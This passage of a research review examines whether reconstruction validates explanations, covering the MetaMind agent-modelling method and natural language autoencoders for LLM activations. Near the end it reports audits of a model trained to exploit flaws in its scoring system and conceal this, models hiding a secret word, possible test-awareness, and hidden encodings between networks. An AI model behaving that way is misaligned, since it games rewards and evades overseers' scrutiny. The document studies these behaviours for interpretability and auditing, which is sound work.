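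In their simulation, each walker had its own preferences among destinations and took the shortest route, but none had beliefs that could differ from the facts. The "belief" layer therefore had no differences in belief to represent. The network with all three layers still predicted better than versions with one or two, so a layer can improve predictions without representing what its name suggests.

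The researchers propose tying each layer to something observable. Desires would be similar for walks to the same destination, beliefs would have to predict features of the surroundings, and intentions would have to match the next few points on the route. In their later study, they used the simulator's labels instead.

Mathematical guarantees about hidden states usually don't extend to the labels either. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a method can separate the hidden "thoughts" that two AI agents share from all their other thoughts. The result holds only up to a permutation, so the method can recover the separate thoughts but not identify which is which.

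### What recorded states can fix

A few correct pairs can settle the labels. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) proved that a single known pair of an original and its translation can identify the whole map, provided the map is one-to-one and sparse. Sparse roughly means that each feature of the original influences only a few features of the translation. In a simple two-dimensional test, the average error was 0.83 without the pair and 0.17 with it.

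When Shrestha and colleagues translated between two kinds of measurement on cells, a single pair helped noticeably only if training also favoured sparse maps. They needed ten pairs to turn outlines of shoes into rotated photographs. They attribute this to imperfect training and to assumptions that real images only approximately meet.

MetaMind has many more pairs, because the agent records its belief, goal and action at every step. If the inverse networks swapped two kinds of belief, their output would not match the records and the inverse loss would rise. Relabelling is also harder because the policy is trained separately and takes beliefs as input in one fixed code, so a recoded belief would usually regenerate the wrong action. The reflection loss can miss only recodings that don't change the policy's action, such as swapping −1 and +1 in the squared-belief example.

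These safeguards keep the inverse networks faithful to the agent's own encoding of its beliefs. But the agent's training doesn't assign a particular number to "the charger is free", so the networks can recover every number in a belief correctly and still leave a human reader unsure what any of them means.

Recorded pairs also cannot restore information that the action does not contain. Shrestha and colleagues' theorem requires a one-to-one map, but squaring sends beliefs of −1 and +1 to the same action, 1. However many steps the robot records, that action will follow one belief about as often as the other.

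## Using one's own models to infer another agent's goal

During training, a MetaMind agent can check its inverse networks' outputs against its own recorded beliefs and goals, but it has no such records for other agents. Wang and colleagues therefore feed another agent's actions to the trained networks as if they were the observer's own. This method, which they call "analogical inference", applies the procedure the agent learned for explaining its own actions to another agent's.

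Suppose agent i is watching agent j. Agent i's inverse networks estimate j's goal and belief from j's actions, and i's own forward models then predict what j will believe and do next. Another network combines the predictions for all agents in view into a "collective belief", which i uses for planning.

Training makes this collective belief match what i itself will believe at the next step, so it also needs no records from other agents. But it doesn't test whether i is right about them. A mistaken estimate of j's belief doesn't raise the training loss if it helps i anticipate its own situation.

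Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already built a simpler version for two players who both see the whole board, with only their goals hidden. Their agent puts itself in the other player's position and adjusts a guess about that player's goal, usually ten times per move, until its own policy gives a high probability to the move the player made. It does this without inverse networks. The method is close to Gallese and Goldman's account of simulation, which the paper cites as an inspiration.

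In one of their games, two players collect coins of three colours. Each player has a secret colour, and both earn points for coins of either player's colour and lose points for coins of the third. Agents that inferred their partner's goal collected clearly more coins of the partner's colour than of the third. Two rival methods learned to predict the partner's next move without inferring a goal. About half of their predictions were correct, but their agents collected the partner's colour no more often than the third.

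### Agents that decide in the same way

The method works only if the observer would have acted as the other agent did, given the same belief and goal. For example, the delivery robot, whose speed equals its goal times its belief, might watch a more cautious robot that drives at half the speed the observer would choose with the same goal and belief. The cautious robot has a goal of 10 and a belief of 0.8, so it drives at speed 4. The observer would drive at that speed with the same belief and a goal of 5. If it attributes that goal and belief to the cautious robot, its policy regenerates the speed exactly, but the inferred goal is half the real one. The reconstruction can't reveal the mistake, because the observer uses the same policy to interpret the speed and to regenerate it.

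Two agents can be alike in this sense and still have different roles. In another of Raileanu and colleagues' games, one player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through it to a goal. The player at the switch has to infer which door the other wants. It can use its own policy for this only if it has also learned to walk to goals. The agents did learn both roles. Raileanu and colleagues left for future work the case where the other player isn't "just like the self".

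Doering and colleagues tested their network on simulated pedestrians it had not encountered before. Given a complete route, it picked the right one of 24 destinations 56.9% of the time, about as often as for familiar pedestrians (55.6%). But the new pedestrians differed from the familiar ones only in their preferences, and chose destinations and routes by the same rules. The result is therefore evidence that inference can transfer to agents with different goals, but not that it can transfer to agents that make decisions differently.

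As Wang and colleagues say, their theorems also cover agents whose networks have different weights or structures. However, the theorems treat every difference between the agents as a source of error, and their guarantee holds only when the total error is small enough.

### Choosing the goal that predicts best

The first theorem assumes that the observer has a list of possible goals and that the other agent's true goal is on it. For each goal on the list, the observer works out what the other agent would do next if it had that goal. It infers a belief from the latest action and the candidate goal, predicts how that belief will change, and applies its own policy to the result. Let F_g(a) be the action it predicts after action a under goal g. The error at step t is then

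φₜ(g) = aₜ₊₁ − F_g(aₜ).

A record of H actions allows H − 1 predictions. The total error of a goal is

d(g) = √(Σ ‖φₜ(g)‖²),

where the sum runs over those predictions. The observer chooses the goal with the smallest total.

This is a harder test than the reflection loss, because the observer has to predict the next action rather than regenerate the one from which the network inferred the belief. A goal can reconstruct every observed action perfectly and still predict the next one badly.

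Whether the observer chooses correctly depends on two quantities, the margin and the mismatch δ. The margin is the distance between the true goal's predictions and those of its closest rival, measured over the whole record. The mismatch δ is an upper limit on the error in the true goal's predictions that arises because the observer's models don't describe the other agent exactly. Each step contributes the difference between the two agents' policies, plus the difference between the ways their beliefs change and the error in the inferred belief, both weighted in proportion to how strongly a change in belief can affect the action. The contributions are then combined across steps like the errors above, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

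By Theorem 1, the observer picks the true goal if the mismatch is less than half the margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and the mismatch is 0.3. The true goal's total error is then at most 0.3. Every rival goal's predictions differ from the true goal's by at least 1, so its total error is at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the mismatch were 0.6, the true goal's error could be 0.6 and a rival's only 0.4, so the observer might choose the wrong goal.

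One line of the published proof gives a stronger bound than this, that every rival's error is at least the true goal's error plus the margin. This bound is false. If the true goal predicts a speed of 1, a rival predicts 2 and the other agent drives at 1.3, the margin is 1 and the true goal's error is 0.3. The rival's error should then be at least 1.3, but it is 0.7. The triangle inequality guarantees only that the rival's error is at least the margin minus the true goal's error, which is still enough to prove the theorem.

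The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the mismatch can be large even when the observer is watching an exact copy of itself. The belief network outputs a single belief even when several would have led to the same action, and the resulting error counts towards the mismatch. The proof also assumes that the other agent's actions come directly from its policy, but in MetaMind a planner chooses them.

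Another difficulty is that, in the proof, the other agent's next belief depends only on its last belief and action, not on anything it sees in the meantime. The student in the food-truck example turned back because he saw the Lebanese truck. To apply the theorem to him, we would have to count that surprise as part of the mismatch.

An observer can use its own models to calculate how far apart the goals' predictions are, but it can't calculate the mismatch, because that depends on the other agent's real policy and beliefs. Wang and colleagues don't estimate either quantity for their test agents. Their theorem therefore explains why the method can succeed, but an observer can't use it to tell whether its inference about a new partner is reliable.

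### Where the margin comes from

Wang and colleagues write that the theorem justifies the reconstruction check because the check reduces the true goal's error and enlarges the effective margin. The proof takes the margin as given and does not establish either effect.

The delivery robot shows how the check can succeed when the margin is zero. For any goal g high enough to explain the robot's speed, the belief network can output the speed divided by g, and the policy will regenerate the speed exactly. If beliefs never change, the predicted speed also stays the same under every such goal, so the observer has no basis for choosing between them.

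Now suppose the robots know that occupied chargers tend to become free, so the probability they assign to the charger being occupied halves every minute. The robot is driving at speed 4, and the observer is considering two goals.

| Candidate goal | Belief inferred from speed 4 | Predicted belief a minute later | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the true goal) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 7 |

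The margin is now 2.5. The robot speeds up to 4.5, so the observer correctly chooses 5. A goal of 10 would still pass the reconstruction check, with a belief of 0.4 in the first minute and 0.45 in the second. The forward model of beliefs counts against that goal, because a belief of 0.4 should have risen to 0.7.

The check may even reduce the margin. If the belief network always output 0.8, a goal of 10 would regenerate a speed of 8, which would immediately look wrong. Training the network to find a belief that regenerates the action from any estimated goal can remove such differences.

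The cautious robot from before, with a goal of 10 and a belief that rises from 0.8 to 0.9, would also drive at 4 and then 4.5. The observer would choose 5 again, this time wrongly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the difference between the two robots' policies alone adds 4.5 to the mismatch, which is more than half the margin (1.25).

In the table, the right goal is paired with the right belief because this robot's speed and goal together determine its belief. The theorem doesn't guarantee this in general. In the squared-belief example, an observer that knew the goal still couldn't recover the belief.

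A lemma in the same paper gives a lower bound on the margin. Let ρ be the smallest distance between two goals on the list, each written as a vector. Let σ be how much the predictions change per unit change in the goal, in the direction where they change least. Then the margin is at least ½σρ, provided the goals are close enough together for σ to stay roughly constant between them. If some change to the goal would not affect the predictions, σ is zero and the lemma doesn't guarantee a positive margin.

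The published proof of the lemma sets the true goal's error to zero. The observer would then predict the other agent perfectly, and a theorem about mismatch would be unnecessary. But the same calculation works without this assumption if we apply it to the difference between two goals' errors, which is how Theorem 1 defines the margin.

### Watching for longer

Theorem 2 gives a length of observation that is enough to identify the goal. It assumes that in every window of m consecutive predictions, any change to the goal would make a noticeable difference to the predicted actions. The number β measures how large a difference. The number of observed actions, H, is sufficient if

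H ≥ 1 + m(⌊L⌋ + 1), where L = (4δ / (ρ√β))²,

and the brackets around L mean rounding down. For example, let the mismatch be 0.5, the separation between goals 1, β = 1 and m = 2. Then L = 4 and the observer needs 1 + 2 × 5 = 11 actions.

The formula comes from combining the lemma with Theorem 1. After q complete windows, σ is at least √(qβ), so the margin is at least ½ρ√(qβ). Half of that bound must exceed the mismatch. In the example, four windows give exactly 0.5, which isn't quite enough, and five give 0.56. Five windows of two predictions each require 11 actions.

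Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger mismatch calls for longer observation. But the calculation holds the mismatch at 0.5 however long the observer watches, whereas their definition adds another squared error with every prediction. If the error per prediction is a constant α, the mismatch after N predictions is α√N, so it grows at the same rate as the guaranteed margin. With an error of 0.2 per prediction and the other values as before, the mismatch stays too large for ever:

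| Predictions | Mismatch | Half the guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 6.32 | 5.59 |

When N is a whole number of windows, it cancels out of the condition, leaving α < ¼ρ√(β/m). Here the limit is about 0.18. An observer gets its guarantee after the first window if its error is below this limit, and otherwise never gets it. Watching for longer is certain to help only if the error per prediction shrinks, perhaps because the observer is learning how its partner behaves.

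The observer can still infer the right goal without a guarantee. Longer observation averages out random errors, though not a lasting difference in how the two agents make decisions. Suppose again that the true goal predicts a speed of 1 at every step and a rival goal predicts 2. If the other agent always drives at 1.6 because it has a different policy, the rival fits better however long the observer watches. But if the agent's speed at each step is randomly either 0.4 or 1.6, with equal probability, the squared error averages 0.36 for the true goal and 1.36 for the rival, so the true goal will almost certainly fit better eventually.

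The assumption about windows is also demanding. A goal in MetaMind is a list of 128 numbers, and the predictions in each window must change when the goal changes in any direction. If an action consists of 10 numbers, this takes at least 13 predictions, and the formula then requires at least 14 actions even when there is no mismatch. Distinguishing three goals may take far fewer, because the predictions only need to reflect the directions in which those three differ.

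### Battles in StarCraft

Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind on small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced these tests. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only a limited area around that unit, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. On the map 3s_vs_5z, three units called stalkers have to lure five enemy zealots into chasing them while keeping their distance. On another map, corridor, six zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 enemy zerglings can't surround them.

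A MetaMind agent first trains alone and then applies its inverse networks to its teammates. Wang and colleagues compared it with four other methods. MARIE also uses a world model, but trains it with information from the whole team. DCWMC's agents train separately and learn to send one another messages. MAPPO and MBVD are reinforcement-learning methods with centralised training. All the methods were limited to 100,000 game steps of practice on most maps, 200,000 on 3s_vs_5z and 2c_vs_64zg, and 400,000 on corridor. The table gives the percentage of battles each method won on seven of the 13 maps, and the number of different goals that Wang and colleagues define for each map.

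| Map | Goals | MetaMind | MARIE | DCWMC | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 | 95.5 | 96.2 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 1 | 80.4 | 72.4 | 46.1 | 0.0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 1 | 29.8 | 23.5 | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| corridor | 1 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 41.2 | 0.0 |
| 2s3z | 2 | 84.6 | 82.3 | 54.8 | 31.2 |
| 1c3s5z | 3 | 87.6 | 85.0 | 58.6 | 18.4 |
| MMM | 3 | 85.7 | 83.2 | 68.1 | 11.2 |

Averaged over all 13 maps, MetaMind won 83% of its battles, MARIE 81% and DCWMC 57%. MARIE did slightly better on four easy maps, and MetaMind led on the other nine by 0.9 to 8 points. Matching MARIE is a good result for agents that train without the team's combined information. MAPPO's zero scores are mostly due to the short training, since it learns to win on the corridor map with more training.

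A second experiment comes closer to testing whether an agent can understand an unfamiliar partner. Wang and colleagues trained a population of agents for each of eight maps, then replaced one member of a fully trained team with an agent from that population. MetaMind's median win rate, averaged across the maps, was 62.7%, compared with 25.9% for MARIE. The gap was similar in weaker runs, with 25th-percentile win rates averaging 59.4% for MetaMind and 23.0% for MARIE. DCWMC's teams broke down because the newcomer didn't share their message code.

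The difference is large, but the replacement was another agent trained on the same map, so it probably made decisions in much the same way as the teammate it replaced. Wang and colleagues also describe a procedure for adjusting MetaMind's belief network to a new partner from a short record of the partner's actions, and don't mention anything similar for MARIE. Some of the gap may come from this adaptation, or from MARIE's centralised training, which can leave teammates dependent on one another's habits.

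The adjustment procedure infers a belief from one action, predicts the next belief, and compares the prediction with the belief that a slowly updated copy of the network infers from the next action. It never uses the partner's real belief, so an observer that mistook the cautious robot's goal of 10 for 5 would pass this test too. It would infer a belief of 0.8 from the first speed and 0.9 from the second, as its forward model predicts.

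### Do these battles require inference?

Wang and colleagues list goals for 12 maps. Nine of these maps have only one goal, so choosing the best-fitting goal can't go wrong. The other three (2s3z, 1c3s5z and MMM) have as many goals as the team has types of unit. An agent might succeed on these maps by recognising how each type of unit usually behaves, without learning much else about what its teammates want.

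If inferring goals were the source of MetaMind's advantage, we would expect the largest gains on those three maps. Its lead over MARIE there is between 2.3 and 2.6 points, compared with 8 points on 3s_vs_5z and 6.3 on 2c_vs_64zg, which have one goal each. Wang and colleagues say the advantage is clearest on maps with mixed teams, but their examples are 3s_vs_4z, 3s_vs_5z and corridor, where every teammate is the same type of unit. Inferring teammates' beliefs might still help on these maps, but the win rates don't separate that effect from the effects of MetaMind's other differences from MARIE, such as its planner.

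Some of the battles hardly require an agent to look at its surroundings. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that knew only their own identity and how many steps had passed, so they could do little more than repeat a memorised sequence of actions. These agents did as well as MAPPO agents with normal vision on 2s3z and 1c3s5z. They failed completely on corridor, where MetaMind did well but had only one goal to consider. A high win rate on 2s3z or 1c3s5z therefore isn't evidence that an agent inferred mental states, although doing so could still help it learn those maps faster, because Ellis and colleagues gave their agents much more practice.

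Ellis and colleagues also found that each unit in these battles sees so far that its teammates rarely know anything it needs and can't see or work out for itself. An agent therefore has little reason to work out how another's beliefs differ from its own. Their new benchmark varies the units and starting positions in every battle, and has a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it. This benchmark would be a better test of a method like MetaMind.

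Even in a harder battle, winning would be indirect evidence. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) reviewed 113 works on systems that model other agents. They classed MetaMind's main tests as measuring whether the team reaches its objective and how it copes with a new partner. They compare such tests to judging a negotiation assistant by the deals it gets. An assistant can get a good deal without predicting the other side's response. Conversely, in a study of tutoring software that they cite, the model that better predicted learners' behaviour led to a teaching policy with worse results.

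Wang and colleagues report how quickly MetaMind identifies goals. An agent trained on one map needed 5.3 steps on average, and an agent trained on all the maps, which together have 17 goals, needed 12.3. The researchers take this as a sign that the second agent still infers goals accurately, but they don't report how often either agent was right. It also isn't clear what an agent identifies in 5.3 steps on a map with one goal. Raileanu and colleagues measured both speed and accuracy. They counted a goal as correctly inferred only if the estimate stayed right until the end of the game, which happened in about 60–80% of games. In two of the three games they tested, 80% of the correct estimates had settled within the first five moves.

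None of these tests isolates the effect of the reconstruction check, because Wang and colleagues report no results for MetaMind without the reflection loss. Their training listing omits that loss, so the published win rates may come from agents that never used the check. Once the agents start working in teams, the listing shows updates only to the network that forms collective beliefs.

Doering and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two networks that predict a pedestrian's destination. The first has to base its prediction on the pedestrian's inferred beliefs and preferences, together with the current route. The second had the same training signals, but its destination predictor could bypass the inferred states. When the pedestrians had unfamiliar combinations of false beliefs, the first network predicted the right destination 51.9% of the time and the second 43.6%. Because the training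 signals were the same, the difference can be attributed to how information flows through the networks.

### Hidden partners and unlisted goals

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MetaMind depends on observing its partners. If something blocks the view, a sensor fails or the agent mistakes one partner for another, the observed behaviour constrains the inferred beliefs and goals too weakly, and the errors spread to the collective belief and the plan. They suggest letting agents send short messages when observation isn't enough, although MetaMind's main attraction was working without communication.

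Wang and colleagues also assume that the agents share the same set of tasks, and warn that this may fail if partners are competitive or only loosely cooperative, or if there are many unknown goals. Choosing the goal with the smallest error always returns one from the list, even when the real goal isn't on it. An observer could detect this if it knew the limit on its mismatch. If the mismatch is at most 0.3, for instance, the true goal can't have an error of 0.5, so if every listed goal has an error of 0.5 or more, the true goal isn't on the list. Wang and colleagues propose adding a measure of confidence, so that an agent can recognise an unfamiliar goal and learn it.

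The MetaMind tests all took place in simulation. The researchers expect sensor noise, delays and changing conditions to make the inferences less accurate in real robots, and they leave work with human partners for later. A person is also likely to differ more from a MetaMind agent than the replacement teammates did, so the agent's own models would fit that person less well.

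## Reconstruction as a test of explanations of a language model's internal states

MetaMind's tests did not measure how often an explanation that regenerates the behaviour is true. Researchers have come closer to measuring this for language models, although they reconstruct an internal activation, not behaviour. An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes at one of its layers when it processes a token (a word or part of a word). It carries information about the text so far and about what may come next, but a person can't tell what the numbers mean by looking at them.

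In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of networks to put activations into words. An autoencoder turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is a short passage of English. One network, the verbalizer, describes an activation, and the other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

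### From numbers to English and back

Both networks start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in the place where it would normally receive a token. The reconstructor reads the description and outputs a list of numbers. If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training reduces the average squared error

L = E‖h − ĥ‖².

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

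FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖².

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The reconstructor learns from the size and direction of its errors. The verbalizer has to learn by trial and error because it outputs words, which cannot change by small amounts. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that led to better reconstructions.

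The loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both networks on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. Later they penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the networks were probably not relying on a hidden code.

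The descriptions also became more informative. On five tests where the researchers could tell what an activation should contain, scores rose during training for three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. But many of the descriptions' claims about the text were false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

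### Informative descriptions with false details

A description can be informative without being true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the two properties separately in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. One AI judge read only the description and answered questions about the text the model had been reading, such as its topic or tense. A second judge checked the description's claims against that text.

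They tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. Across 12 kinds of question, with 112 examples of each, the first judge was right 79–86% of the time. In another 500 cases, it picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims the second judge checked. That last range excludes claims about what would come next or what the model was computing, which cannot be checked against the text.

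In one case, the text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a performer whose stage name was Jonn Hart. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it suggested the wrong names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models, errors increased as reconstruction improved. They combined unsupported claims and writing defects into an index, whose correlation with the FVE during training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The original study, which used other models and another judge, found a flat rate instead. The correlation alone does not show that better reconstruction causes more errors, because anything else that changes steadily during training would also correlate with the FVE.

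A reconstructor can work well from a description with many wrong details if its output depends little on those details. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05.

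This 2% is the share of claims on which the reconstruction detectably depended, not the share that were true. It is probably too low, because the score responds weakly even to information that the activation is known to contain. The overall meaning mattered much more than the details. Paraphrasing whole descriptions left the score at 0.75, while hiding their content words reduced it to 0.04.

In a separate check, a judge rated about 75% of the claims in randomly chosen descriptions as false. When another judge picked the most truthful of five descriptions, the share fell only to 69%.

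The reconstructor can also depend on false details. Dingeto trained small models on invented stories so that the true content of every story was known. When one story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, the verbalizer placed Mia at a market with a mirror, and the reconstruction still scored 0.94. Replacing "market" with another place lowered the score by 0.10, while replacing the correct name lowered it by only 0.01. The verbalizer and reconstructor were using "market" to encode something other than a market.

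Such codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training. A separately trained reconstructor could not decode them but still used the true claims, so a second reconstructor can help expose a code. Dingeto found no sign of a code in the released Qwen autoencoder, whose score held up when its explanations were reworded.

The first stage of training strongly influences what the descriptions claim. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started an autoencoder on implausible statements instead of Claude's ordinary guesses. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as the usual kind, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

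### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that these failures follow from the test itself. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it without explaining what it does in the model.

They imagine a description that says a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to pick out the state, the reconstruction would be just as good if the second part were missing or false, for example if it said the model is estimating the reader's social class. If changing the second part does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on whether the new wording moves the rebuilt activation closer to the original, so it still doesn't test whether the wording is true.

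Šekrst and Geld contrast reconstruction with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An analysis of the model suggested that it first represented Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers suppressed the part that seemed to represent Texas and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what that part did, the change would probably not have had this effect. Reconstruction does not test such a prediction about what the model will do.

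It seems right that a good reconstruction doesn't certify what a description claims, but the score has some relation to truth. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true ones harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, though the effect was too noisy to reliably check any one claim. Šekrst and Geld answer that deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones, as we would expect if the score measures closeness. They add that all the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning.

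*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether descriptions help a reader tell a true account from a false one, using 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, an AI system wrote a short true account and several fluent rivals, each with one or two false claims. Judges then ranked the accounts using different evidence. A gain of 0% means the evidence helped no more than evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

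Readers of the Qwen descriptions could often tell which conversation an account belonged to, with gains of 58–74%. When an AI judge had to separate the true account from close rivals, it gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Denamganaï proves that reconstruction scores cannot detect a consistent relabelling, but for Qwen he found no evidence that private codes caused the poor results.

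### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues point out that ordinary reconstruction also fails to reward some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point east, west, north or south, and it actually points east. A description that says only "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor has no better single guess than before. In general, the lowest expected squared error is

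2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. In this example μ is zero with or without the description, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing by giving the information.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise using the description. If noise has moved the activation to a point between east and north, the reconstructor can use the description "east or west" to infer that the original was east. The verbalizer now earns a reward for this partial information. Flow-NLA repeats this at many levels of noise, so the reward depends on the whole range of activations that fit a description, not just their average.

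Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on the same three models. "Standard" in the table means ordinary reconstruction, and the second column of numbers gives the share of checked claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

| Model and training | Questions answered correctly | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
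| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma, standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus, standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The descriptions were about as informative as before and contained fewer unsupported claims, so descriptions can be useful without the rise in errors. Most claims were still unsupported, though. The example with four directions explains why standard training can overlook true information, but not why it would encourage false details. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their new reward may still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

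A more direct remedy is to train the verbalizer with a judge that rewards verifiably true claims and penalises false ones. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added such a judge for the last 50 rounds of training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they used a similar judge throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but mainly by becoming vague.

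Dingeto instead changes the model under study, training it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the invented stories, new verbalizers then reported those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In a small language model trained on ordinary text, 44% of the words the verbalizer reported were in the passage, compared with 6% without this training. A simple classifier that read the activations directly was more reliable than the English descriptions.

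### Are the descriptions useful anyway?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and treating these as hypotheses to check by other means, since they do not take reconstruction as proof. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, early on, the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

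They also tested AI agents as auditors of a model with a hidden goal. Its developers had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Agents given the descriptions could discover the goal without access to the model's training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word for most of the models by describing how each model's activations differed from those of the original version.

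Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things the model represents but does not readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B about the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the request, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

They also followed 12 training runs of 500 rounds each. Every test score improved sharply in the first 100 rounds, but after that the results diverged.

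| What the description should reveal | Size of the test | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model conceals | 20 models, 100 prompts each | Mostly kept improving |
| A concept that researchers added to the activations | 58 concepts, 48 documents | Mostly kept improving |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | 438 cases with influence, 438 without | Flat |
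| The age of a blog's author | 901 posts | Flat |
| The period of a book | 996 excerpts | Declined |
| A plausible method behind a maths answer | 4,913 problems | Declined |

Reconstruction kept improving while the last two scores fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces some information an auditor would want with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. The other scores may have stayed flat because the activations contain little more to find. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which descriptions were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Denamganaï's results on misleading hints point to a different problem, since a simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations but readers of the descriptions recovered little of it.

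Šekrst and Geld accept that descriptions can be a good source of hypotheses, but they object that auditors most want to use them where independent checks are missing, such as when a model may be hiding a goal or may suspect that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such suspicion in 16 sets of tests. In ten sets, descriptions suggested it in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced it. Descriptions suggested it in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate changed in the expected direction when the researchers made the tests more realistic or altered the model's activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same pattern without any belief about being tested.

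Their own proposal suggests that some checks are possible. An auditor could edit the doubtful part of a description, rebuild the activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet. They replaced words associated with a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with ones associated with "mouse", and about half the time the model changed its rhyme to match. This is good evidence that the state influences the choice of rhyme. A similar edit could show that a suspected goal influences a model's actions, although it might not settle whether "goal" is the right word.

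### Which lessons apply to behaviour

Explanations of behaviour can also be informative but partly false. Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that parts of an inferred belief could become less accurate during training while the reconstruction improves. Developers of a system like MetaMind could test for this by tracking errors in the recovered beliefs and goals separately throughout training.

The error rates in these studies don't apply to MetaMind. A description contains many separate claims, and the verbalizer that writes it learned first from Claude's guesses and then from reconstruction. MetaMind's inverse networks can instead learn from the agent's own records.

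Reconstructing behaviour can also provide stronger evidence than reconstructing activations in one respect. A belief and a goal are supposed to cause an action, so if the inferred pair reproduces the action, it would at least have led the policy to choose that action. An English description did not cause the activation, and the reconstructor is only a learned translator, so a good reconstruction does not show that the description would have led the model to produce the activation.

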